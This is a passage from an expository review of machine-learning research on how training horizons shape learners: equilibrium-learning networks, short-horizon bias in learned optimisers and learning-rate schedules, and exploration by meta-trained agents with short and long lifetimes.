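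The start of training probably explains the networks' choice. Untrained opponents are unpredictable, and against one that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 0.5 on average while hunting alone earns x. If x is greater than 0.5, both networks learn to hunt alone, and by the time they are predictable, neither can gain by changing. Early payoffs can therefore determine which equilibrium a learner reaches, even if they don't prevent it from reaching one.

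### What the training rewards

Part of the difference between the two sets of network results comes from how researchers score a wrong answer. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which raising one payoff from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε switches one player's act in the only equilibrium. A network that learns by copying equilibria has to reproduce this switch, and choosing the wrong act counts as a complete failure even though its regret is only ε.

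Copying is even harder if a game has several equilibria. Another of their games has two pure equilibria, which pay the players 1 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 1, while any other pair of acts pays nothing. If half the training examples give one equilibrium as the answer and half give the other, a network that minimises its average squared error will give every act a probability of 50%. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain 0.125 by always choosing the act that can earn it 1. Conflicting examples can't explain errors in games with a single equilibrium, though.

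Duan and colleagues avoid both problems by training networks to reduce the largest gain any player could get by switching strategies. They prove that, given enough sample games, a network can learn to approximate equilibria by this measure nearly as well on new games from the same source as the best network of its type. The theorem does not establish how good that best network is.

Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, also trained a network without examples of correct answers. Their network finds correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. It could handle games larger than those it was trained on.

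Evolution in Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's model selects agents by their total payoff against the whole population, which always includes some new, badly behaved programs. The best reply to such opponents is often not the equilibrium action. Condorelli and Furlan's networks, by contrast, play only each other, and each replies better as the other becomes more predictable. If a network trained this way played among the evolved programs, it might well earn less than they do, just as the equilibrium players did.

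### Depth, design and information

A larger network doesn't automatically find better equilibria. *NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) compared several network designs on random two-player games with 16 actions per player and payoffs typically about 1 in size. When a plain, fully connected network chose the strategies, a player could still gain 0.39 on average by switching to another. The paper's own design, which treats a game as the same when its actions are listed in a different order, did far better. The plain network had at least as many adjustable weights as the largest version of that design.

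The new design is a series of blocks, each refining the result of the one before. The possible gain was 0.21 with two blocks, 0.043 with four, and 0.031 with eight. A network with eight blocks but a quarter of the width reached 0.034. The number of calculation steps therefore mattered much more than the width, which makes sense if finding an equilibrium involves going back and forth between the two players' reasons to switch. Plain networks can still do well in small games, as Condorelli and Furlan's did.

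The players must also know their opponent's payoffs. When Condorelli and Furlan withhold them, the networks learn to choose the action with the highest expected payoff against an opponent that chooses at random. This is the same as choosing the action with the highest total payoff, one of the rules that best described Sgroi and Zizzo's networks. A network that receives the opponent's payoffs but hasn't learned to use them would behave in much the same way, so limited training or capacity could explain Sgroi and Zizzo's result, even though they trained their networks to play equilibria.

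An animal rarely knows what its opponent stands to gain, though Condorelli and Furlan argue that full information is realistic in some settings, such as traffic, where each driver understands fairly well what the others want. Without full information, an agent has to learn about the game by playing it, so learning quickly within each game is again an advantage.

### Language models that train on one game

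The networks that came close to equilibrium were trained on an enormous variety of games. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) tested training on much less variety. They took 49 small language models, with at most 3 billion parameters each, and trained separate copies of each model on one of 15 classic games. Each copy was trained on 20,000 examples, with different payoffs and randomly chosen labels for the actions, and learned to give the equilibrium answer. They then measured how much closer this training brought the copy's choices to equilibrium in the other 14 games.

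The training game and the test game together explained 77% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of language model explained about 3%. Training on the prisoner's dilemma greatly improved play in Deadlock and Compromise, two other games in which defecting is always better, and training on either of those also improved play in the prisoner's dilemma. There was no meaningful transfer between these three games and Harmony, in which cooperating is always better.

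If the models had learned to look for an act that is better whatever the opponent does, the prisoner's dilemma should have prepared them for Harmony as well. They may instead have learned to choose the act that leaves them ahead of the opponent when the two choose differently. In all four games, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the cooperator, so this rule always selects defection, which is the right answer in the first three games and the wrong one in Harmony. This can be only part of the explanation, because such a rule should harm play in Harmony, and Caiata and colleagues report little effect in either direction.

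Some of the improvement may also come from the models becoming less certain. Chicken (another name for Hawk–Dove), Entry Game and Pure Coordination were the best games to train on. The target in each was a mixed strategy, and in Pure Coordination it was always to choose each act half the time. If a model gives the wrong act a probability of 100% in a game with a pure equilibrium, its squared error is 1. If training on Pure Coordination moves it to 50% for each act, the error falls to 0.25. The model would then score much closer to equilibrium without having learned which act is better.

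## Optimisers tuned on short training runs

Condorelli and Furlan's networks learned by gradient descent, with settings the researchers chose. An outer loop can instead choose those settings, or design the whole optimiser, which is the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. An optimiser is a learning rule, so tuning one by gradient descent directly tests whether such tuning favours early payoff, as natural selection does in O'Connor's model. A high payoff here means a low loss, where loss measures the network's error.

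The learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights, is usually the most important setting. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the weights keep overshooting. Practitioners often start with a high rate and lower it on a schedule.

An outer loop may need thousands of attempts to find a good schedule, and each attempt is a training run. Full-length runs would take far too much compute, so researchers typically score schedules on runs of a few hundred steps and hope the results carry over. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that short runs favour learning rates that are far too small for long ones, an effect they call short-horizon bias.

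### Steep and shallow directions

Wu and colleagues first study a toy problem, the noisy quadratic. The loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Each weight θᵢ has its best value at 0, and its curvature hᵢ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Because each training step uses only a small sample of the data, the bottom of the bowl appears to be at a random point cᵢ, with mean 0 and variance σᵢ². A step with learning rate α changes the weight from θᵢ to

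θᵢ − αhᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ).

Let Aᵢ be the mean squared error of the weight, the average of θᵢ². After the step it becomes

(1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ².

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise that the step adds. The expected loss is ½ΣhᵢAᵢ, plus a constant that no schedule can remove and that the figures below leave out. The next step's loss is therefore

½Σhᵢ[(1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ²].

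Its derivative with respect to α is −Σhᵢ²Aᵢ + αΣhᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²), which is zero when

α = Σhᵢ²Aᵢ / Σhᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²).

A schedule that uses this rate at every step is greedy, because its horizon is a single step.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The noise variance is 1 in both, and the mean squared errors start at 1 and 100, so each direction contributes half of the initial loss. The table compares the greedy schedule with a fixed rate of 0.5.

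| Steps taken | Next greedy rate | Loss, greedy | Loss, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The steep direction dominates the formula because the curvatures enter as squares and cubes. Once the error in that direction is small compared with the noise, a lower rate reduces the loss fastest because it damps the jitter there. But at that lower rate, the shallow direction hardly moves. After 100 steps, the greedy schedule has removed nearly all of the steep direction's error but only 10% of the shallow direction's. The fixed rate has removed 63% of the shallow direction's error.

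The greedy schedule keeps learning, unlike O'Connor's generalisers, which eventually stop improving. But it needs roughly 2,300 steps to halve the shallow error, against 69 at the fixed rate. The fixed rate also stops improving eventually, because the noise permanently maintains a third of the steep error, and by around step 5,000 the greedy schedule is ahead again. The better rule therefore changes twice as the horizon grows. The greedy schedule would be better if judged by limiting payoff, even though it does worse for thousands of steps in between.

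Early and late payoffs conflict in this problem only if there is noise and the curvature is uneven. Without noise, greedily choosing both the learning rate and the momentum (the fraction of the previous step carried into the next) gives, at every step, the lowest loss that any gradient-based optimiser can reach. Wu and colleagues also prove that, without momentum, the greedy learning rate is optimal when every direction has the same curvature and noise. Neural-network training generally has noise and uneven curvature.

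They then tried a version with 1,000 directions and tuned a schedule to minimise the loss at step 250. That schedule reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings they found and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

### From the toy problem to networks

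For a test on a real network, Wu and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They tuned the starting rate α₀ and the exponent β of the schedule

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The shorter the horizon, the faster the chosen schedule lowered the rate, and the values of β for the shortest and longest horizons differed by more than a factor of 100. They then trained a network for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The one tuned for 100 steps led at first but ended with a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the one tuned for 20,000.

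That ratio overstates the practical difference, since training losses on MNIST can be very close to zero. Wu and colleagues say the differences in classification error were less drastic, although even the 1,000-step schedule did noticeably worse on test images than the longer ones.

The schedule's formula also makes the failure worse. To halve the rate within 100 steps, β has to be about 35. By step 5,000, the same exponent has cut the rate by a factor of 34 billion. A schedule that is only somewhat too cautious at step 100 can therefore stop learning altogether later.

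A second experiment avoided this problem by retuning the learning rate and momentum throughout training, looking five steps ahead each time. Wu and colleagues tried it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Whatever the initial settings, the learning rate soon fell to a very low value, and the networks learned more slowly than with a fixed rate chosen by hand. When they removed the noise from the look-ahead by reusing one batch of data for all five steps, the learning rate rose so high that training became unstable.

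The outer loop in these experiments optimised its objective well, but the objective was at fault. Wu and colleagues warn that a weak outer loop can hide the bias by getting stuck at settings that happen to work, in which case improving it would make the trained networks worse. They also point out that short horizons are sometimes appropriate. A short horizon is right for a learner that will see only a few examples of each new task, much as it is for an animal whose problems change often. The bias arises when the outer loop selects settings on short runs and people then use them on long ones.

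### Longer runs and unbiased shortcuts

The obvious remedy, scoring optimisers on longer runs, is difficult for reasons that Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) explain in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. Computing a gradient through a whole run normally means storing every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the length of the run. The outer loop also updates only once per run, and over many steps the gradient may explode or shrink to almost nothing.

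Researchers therefore often cut each run into short segments and update the optimiser after each one. But an ordinary gradient from a segment reflects only that segment's loss, so it misses any benefit that appears in later segments, even if training continues to the end of the run. In one test problem, this gradient pointed in the wrong direction with segments of 1 or 10 steps and in the right direction with segments of 100.

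Persistent evolution strategies (PES) keep the short segments and remove the bias. Evolution strategies in general run several copies of an optimiser, make small random changes to each copy's parameters, and move the parameters towards the changes that came with lower losses. Let εⱼ be the random change to a copy in segment j, and Lⱼ the loss in that segment. The ordinary truncated method gives segment j's loss the weight εⱼ, so it adds up

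ε₁L₁ + ε₂L₂ + ε₃L₃ + …

PES lets each copy continue from where it stopped and weights each loss by all the changes so far:

ε₁L₁ + (ε₁ + ε₂)L₂ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)L₃ + …

If a change in the first segment raises the loss there but lowers it in the tenth, PES includes both effects, but this makes its estimates noisier. When Vicol and colleagues divided a fixed sequence into more and more segments, the variance fell at first and then grew in proportion to the number of segments. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, avoid this growth by giving each copy one random change and keeping it for the whole run.

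PES corrected the bias when Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with runs of 5,000 steps. With segments of 10 and 100 steps, the truncated method settled on poor schedules, while PES found the right ones. PES also produced better learned optimisers from 1,000-step runs cut into segments of only four steps. However, the score covers only the length of the full run, so tuning an optimiser with PES on 1,000-step runs does not take its performance at step 50,000 into account.

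Another approach is to vary the length of the runs. Many researchers draw each length from a log-uniform distribution, which makes a run between 100 and 200 steps as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000. If lengths range from 100 to 2,000 steps, half of the runs are shorter than about 450, and only 16% of all training steps come after step 1,000, so the outer loop still trains mostly on early steps. Others start with short runs and gradually lengthen them. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, say that researchers usually do this cautiously, because long runs can destabilise an optimiser that hasn't yet learned reliable updates.

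### Learned optimisers on longer runs

A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written update formula with a small neural network that takes in information such as recent gradients and outputs a change for each weight. Even without an explicit learning rate, it can learn to take smaller steps as training proceeds, so short-horizon bias can affect it too.

The most compute-intensive attempt so far is VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues published in 2022 after using 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Its meta-training included runs of 200,000 steps. In *Train Small, Generalize Large*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) say that VeLO still performs poorly on runs longer than those it was meta-trained on, and on much wider networks.

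Thérien and colleagues' own optimisers, called μLOs, rescale updates according to the width of the network. After meta-training on 1,000-step problems, μLOs worked on runs 25 times as long, which surprised the researchers because their theory covers only width. They compared μLOs with similar learned optimisers that lacked the rescaling and often failed, so the comparison was fairly easy to win. According to *Compute-Efficient Meta-Generalization of Learned Optimizers*, a later presentation of the work, VeLO still does better on tasks unlike those in the μLOs' meta-training.

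In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) also report success on a run 25 times as long as the longest used in meta-training. They meta-trained their optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image-classification tasks, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The optimiser then trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps and did better than both VeLO and AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimiser. It also remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

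But Celo2 leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. In these tests, the user tried seven rates and lowered each along a standard curve. Its predecessor, *Celo* (2025), learned its own schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. Celo2 therefore seems to extend to long runs partly because people set the learning rate and schedule, the choice that short-horizon bias distorts most. Other changes helped too, such as scaling every update to a standard size.

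The outer loop scored VeLO on its final loss and Celo2 on its average loss over the run, which gives more weight to early progress. On the 50,000-step image task, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though only VeLO was scored on final loss. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the optimisers also have different designs, and VeLO set its own learning rate while Celo2 had seven attempts at finding a good one.

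Huang and colleagues try to include more of late training in meta-training without making every run longer. Their method, ELO, saves the network's state at the point in each run where the loss was lowest. The next run starts from a saved state 80% of the time and from scratch otherwise. This alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO also trains the learned optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually phases out the imitation.

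The method was tested on a simple learned optimiser and on Celo2, again with meta-training only on tiny image tasks. The table shows the accuracy of two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, after 50,000 steps.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, with gradually longer runs and some imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| The same, with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
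| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The horizon accounts for only part of the improvement. When Huang and colleagues tested the simple optimiser on a small language model, imitation alone helped considerably. Adding the saved states helped further, and by a growing margin late in training, where correcting short-horizon bias should help. The classifiers are also far larger than the networks used in meta-training, so their size may explain some of the original failure. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimiser Muon still did better than Celo2 with ELO.

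### High rates that look worse until they fall

People can introduce the same bias when they compare learning rates by eye. In the two-direction example, suppose a third run uses a fixed rate of 1. The error in the steep direction then never shrinks, because each step replaces it with an equal amount of noise. After 100 steps, all three runs switch to the greedy rule for ten more steps.

| Rate for the first 100 steps | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 110 |
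|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The run that looks worst at step 100 is the best ten steps later. It has made the most progress in the shallow direction, but noise in the steep direction hides this until the learning rate falls. Wu and colleagues found a similar result in their 1,000-direction problem. Low fixed rates did best when scored by the current loss, but higher ones did better when scored after 50 further steps with a falling rate. A short run can therefore be more informative if it is scored after a brief decay in the learning rate.

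Some developers of language models use a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays high for most of the run and then drops quickly. The more common cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over a length fixed in advance. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* how the loss stays above that of a cosine run during the stable phase, then falls sharply and often ends up lower.

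Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides but move quickly downstream, and lowering the rate lets them settle near the river. This is the noisy quadratic with a long, curving shallow direction. They prove that the schedule works well on such a landscape, but it is a conjecture that real language models have one.

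They have some evidence for it. The loss dips in the middle of a straight line between two sets of weights from the stable phase, as it would between opposite hillsides. It falls steadily along a line between two sets from the decay phase. They also suggest that predictable words, such as those that state facts, form the river, while words with many plausible alternatives form the hillsides. In a toy language with both kinds, a model learned the predictable words in the stable phase and improved on the uncertain ones in the decay phase.

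A run that has finished a cosine schedule is hard to extend, because raising the learning rate again worsens performance and recovery takes a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues found no similar loss when they resumed at a high rate after a short decay. In models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, one run that repeatedly decayed and resumed did about as well at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) as separate cosine runs tuned for each length. They attribute the difference to damage to the model from the cosine schedule's long period of falling rates. If they are right, tuning a schedule for one run length can also make the network harder to train beyond that length.

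## Agents meta-trained for short and long lifetimes

An optimiser tuned on short runs performs badly because people then use it on long ones. But an animal that lives for one summer never gets a long run, and neither does an agent with 20 steps to learn each new task. Meta-training with a fixed number of steps per task is the closest machine learning comes to the animal's case. In most of the experiments below, the agent's weights don't change within a task, and it learns only through its memory of what has happened so far. Its lifetime is the number of steps it gets on each task, which corresponds to the 1,000 rounds between new games in O'Connor's evolutionary model.

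### The best learner for a lifetime

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work out what this training would produce if it succeeded completely. Training searches for the strategy π with the lowest expected loss,

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ).

Here θ is a task, P(θ) is how often it comes up, τ is a sequence of events in that task, and ℓ(π; τ) is the loss of the strategy π on that sequence, such as minus the total reward. The agent never sees θ, so it has to act on the events so far. The Bayes-optimal strategy minimises this sum. An agent following it starts with accurate expectations about how common each task is, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and acts to get the highest expected total reward.

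Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a network has to predict every flip. Among all the coins that have given three heads in four flips, the next flip is heads two-thirds of the time. A network that minimises its loss must predict heads with probability two-thirds, as Bayes' rule does. Nobody has to program the rule in, because the training examples already contain each outcome in the right proportion.

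Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks simple enough for the optimal strategy to be known. Ten were prediction tasks like the coins, and four were bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. Each task lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent. Their internal states also largely matched the Bayes-optimal agent's records of past results, although the networks seemed to keep some useless information, such as the order of heads and tails.

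Mikulik and colleagues add two conditions. The network must be able to represent the optimal strategy, and training must reach it. Either condition may fail on more complex tasks.

In the coin task, the length of the lifetime doesn't affect the best strategy. The network sees the same flips whatever it predicts, so it can make every prediction as good as the evidence allows. In a bandit, the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. To learn about an arm that is probably worse, it has to give up reward now for information that it can use only while the lifetime lasts.

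### When an uncertain arm is worth trying

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analyses a bandit with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that average μ, with noise of standard deviation σₗ. The value of μ is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ. The agent tries the uncertain arm n times, then spends the rest of its T rounds on whichever arm looks better.

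Take σₚ = 1 and no noise. The uncertain arm is the better one in only 16% of lifetimes, but a single pull reveals whether it is. That pull loses 1 on average. In each later round the agent gets μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.083. Trying the arm therefore pays if

(T − 1) × 0.083 > 1,

which first happens at a lifetime of 14 rounds.

With noise, one pull is less informative. After n trials, the agent's estimate of μ varies between lifetimes with a standard deviation of

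s = σₚ² / √(σₚ² + σₗ²/n),

and each later round is worth g = sφ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s) on average, where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The expected total is −n + (T − n)g. Setting σₚ to 1 throughout gives these thresholds:

| Noise σₗ | Trials at the threshold | Shortest lifetime at which trying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 3 | 9 | 368 |

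These thresholds assume that the agent fixes the number of trials in advance. If it could stop after bad results, exploring would be worthwhile at shorter lifetimes in the noisy cases. With a noise of 1, for example, letting the agent decide after the first trial whether to make a second lowers the threshold from 41 rounds to about 27.

For a lifetime of 10 rounds, the best strategy is never to try the uncertain arm. An agent that follows it misses the better arm in 16% of its lifetimes and would keep missing it however long it played, but no other learner earns more on average in 10 rounds. A successful outer loop should therefore sometimes produce behaviour that stays permanently short of the best. This agrees with O'Connor about short lifetimes and with Harley about long ones, at least for a learner with no opponents.

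The Bayes-optimal agent chooses actions only by their average reward over a lifetime. With no noise and 100 rounds, trying the uncertain arm gains 7.2 on average but leaves the agent worse off in 84% of lifetimes, so a cautious agent might well not try it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that people are sensitive to risk, and to situations they know they don't understand, in ways that Bayes-optimal agents are not. It also describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to both.

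Lange and Sprekeler meta-trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each step to the next, on many combinations of σₚ and σₗ. Their behaviour largely matched the theory. Some networks learned to try the uncertain arm and then choose, while others learned to take the safe arm every time, even in lifetimes where it was the worse one. The border between the two behaviours was sharp, and it shifted with longer lifetimes so that more combinations produced networks that tried the uncertain arm before choosing.

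### Short lives and safe rewards

The same researchers then tried a maze of 6 × 6 squares with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, mostly further away. Each time the agent reached a reward, it went back to the starting corner, so it could collect rewards repeatedly if it remembered where they were.

Agents with short training lifetimes learned a fixed walk to the small reward and repeated it. With more time, agents first searched for the medium reward, and with the longest lifetimes they looked for the large one too. After finding it, they took a shorter path back to it. They also switched to the small, nearby reward when too few steps remained for the longer trip.

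Lange and Sprekeler meta-trained agents with lifetimes of 10, 20 or 50 steps and tested them over 100 steps. The agents trained on 10-step lifetimes kept walking to the small reward, although they had plenty of time to find something better. Reward per step fell as the gap between training and test lifetimes widened, whether the test lifetime was longer or shorter.

In the noise-free bandit, an agent trained for 10-round lifetimes never tries the uncertain arm, so it earns 0 in a 100-round test when it could have averaged 7.2. An agent trained for 100-round lifetimes and tested for 10 rounds averages −0.25 when it could have earned 0. Underestimating the lifetime leads to the larger loss here because the agent forgoes payoffs in every remaining round, whereas overestimating it wastes only a limited number of trials.

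Lange and Sprekeler argue that a robot trained in simulation should adapt quickly to its real body, before it damages itself, which gives its designers a reason to meta-train it for a short horizon. But they add that a short horizon also pushes the robot towards fixed habits, so that it explores too little to find the best behaviour.

### Getting stuck before exploration pays

A long lifetime gives an agent a reason to explore, but training may still not produce an agent that does. In the bandit with a noise of 3 and a lifetime of 400 rounds, a little above the threshold, an agent that makes ten trials averages 0.9 over its lifetime, and one that makes none earns 0. An agent that makes two trials averages −1.5, because it gives up reward and learns almost nothing useful. If training starts from an agent that makes a single trial, dropping that trial improves its score and adding another lowers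 it, so small improvements lead away from the best strategy.

Lange and Sprekeler found signs of this when they trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on a bandit just inside the region where learning is optimal. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, while the others explored it to varying degrees. Further inside that region, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

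Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show that the trap can be much harder to escape. In one of their tasks, the first arm of a bandit always pays 0.5, while the others pay 0 on average but include some that pay more than 0.5. With 100 pulls, the best plan is to try the other arms and then stay with the best. At the start of training, however, an agent that finds an excellent arm doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring earns less than pulling the first arm, and training makes exploration rarer. Without exploration, the agent can't learn to use what it would have found, so longer training doesn't help.

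Norman and Clune tested RL², a standard method that trains one network to maximise total reward. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. Its average of 56.1 implies that the fifth run earned about 80. When they reduced the first arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, RL² learned to explore and did well. It therefore earned less in the original version, even though more reward was available there. Both versions allowed 100 pulls, so the lifetime was long enough to reward exploration, but in most runs of the original version the optimisation failed to find that strategy.

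Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in the current episode (one attempt at the task). The explore policy gets credit only if the exploit policy does better afterwards, so a bad result while exploring doesn't count against it. After training, they test different numbers of exploratory episodes before switching to the exploit policy, and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. The length of the lifetime matters mainly at this last step, which requires no retraining.

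The experiments included two further tasks. In the first, an agent moves blindly around a grid for ten episodes. The reward at a new reward location ranges from −4 to 2 and averages −1, and only a third of the locations are worth revisiting. Those give an average reward of 1, so visiting an unknown location is worthwhile only if more than three episodes remain in which to use the result. The second task is a maze with three visible objects, each of which has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1. The table includes VariBAD, a method that separately estimates which task the agent is in, and HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

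| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark grid | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which guarantees a score of zero. No strategy could average more than 0.64. In the bandit, First-Explore even beat Thompson sampling, a specialised method that scored 123.3. (Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.)

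First-Explore also beat its rivals on the versions of the bandit and the grid in which exploring didn't require a sacrifice, and it used a different network and training procedure, so some of its lead must have other causes. The rival methods improved when the sacrifice was removed, which is better evidence for Norman and Clune's explanation than the size of First-Explore's lead.

The method is itself short-sighted, because it credits each exploratory episode only for the result of the next attempt to exploit. An experiment that becomes useful only after a second experiment gets no credit. Norman and Clune also warn that the explore policy ignores negative rewards, so a kitchen robot trying out a recipe might make dangerous mistakes unless training adds a separate safety penalty.

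An earlier paper, *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Garcia and Thomas, 2019), also uses a separate policy for exploration. An ordinary learner handles each task, but an "advisor" chooses its actions whenever it explores. One episode for the advisor is the learner's whole lifetime. The advisor's score is the total reward over that lifetime, including what the learner loses while exploring, so the advisor could in principle fall into the same trap by always recommending a safe action.

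### Exploration without credit for later rewards

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) seems at first to contradict all this. Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 to predict the reward from each action, and their agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Each task stays the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random choice and 1 matches an agent that knows the task in advance.

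On a three-armed bandit, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. As expected, its score fell to about zero when tasks lasted only one episode on average or when its memory held only 32 tokens. Rentschler and Roberts then removed all credit for rewards in later episodes, so that each prediction covered only the current episode. They expected exploration to disappear, but the agent did about as well as before.

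Their explanation is that the transformer's predictions vary haphazardly with the contents of its memory, especially when it has little evidence. Choosing the highest of these predictions then resembles Thompson sampling. They call this an empirical finding without a theoretical basis.

A simpler mechanism could account for part of it. Suppose each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untried arm then has an expected reward of 0.5, and an arm that has failed once has an expected reward of 0.33. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will therefore switch from an arm that has failed once to an untried one, so it explores without giving up any expected immediate reward. In Norman and Clune's bandit, the same agent would never leave the arm with the guaranteed 0.5, because each alternative has an expected reward of 0 until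 tried.

The training data matter too. Rentschler and Roberts generated all their data with random actions, so the agent kept learning about every arm regardless of which one it preferred. RL² learns from its own choices, so once it stops exploring, it stops producing the data that could change its behaviour. The two studies are therefore compatible. Greedy training can produce exploration if trying something new requires little or no sacrifice and the data cover the alternatives even when the agent doesn't prefer them.

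Credit for later episodes did raise the score, from 0.41 to 0.67, in a grid where the agent had to find a path to a goal without falling into holes. Cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 had an even larger effect, lowering the score from 0.67 to 0.12. An agent can't use findings from early exploration once it has forgotten them, so a short memory can have much the same effect as a short lifetime.

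Newer work has focused on this limit. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a long memory that keeps evidence from early exploration for use in later episodes. In long tasks with sparse rewards, its success rate rose quickly while other agents' rates stayed much lower. One of these agents tended to repeat similar explorations. On unfamiliar types of task from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, the new agent's lead in success rate reached about 40%.

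### Telling the learner how much time is left

One way to help an agent that fails because its lifetime has changed is to give it the new lifetime as an input. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* for learned algorithms that determine how an agent should change its behaviour after each batch of experience. One algorithm receives n/N, the share of the lifetime that has passed, and the logarithm of N, the total number of steps. The outer loop trains it on lifetimes of many lengths.

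With a long lifetime, this algorithm typically does worse at any given step than it does with a short one, but it ends up with a higher reward, partly because it keeps the agent's choices varied for longer. The version without time information reduces variety on the same schedule for every lifetime, so a schedule that suits long tasks makes it worse at short ones. The version with time information finished with more reward at every lifetime length tested. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps.

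A second algorithm was meta-trained on a single simplified video game with a fixed lifetime, and received only n/N, the fraction of the lifetime elapsed. Early on, it strongly reinforces actions that turned out well and encourages variety, but near the end it becomes cautious and discourages variety. It carried over to other games and to simulated robots, where it often overtook PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, only towards the end of training.

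Both outer loops scored a learner by its reward at the end of its lifetime, so low reward early on didn't count against it. An outer loop that scored average reward would presumably produce a learner that gives up less early reward for later gains. The results also depended on how the outer loop computed its updates. Jackson and colleagues used evolution strategies, which can score a whole lifetime. When they repeated the training with ordinary gradients through short segments, the learned algorithm earned less and didn't adapt to the length of its lifetime, which is consistent with the short-horizon bias of learned optimisers.

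Lange and Sprekeler's agents also had a clock, but each trained with only one lifetime length, so it could not learn how its behaviour should depend on that length. Training with varied lengths therefore seems as necessary as the clock.

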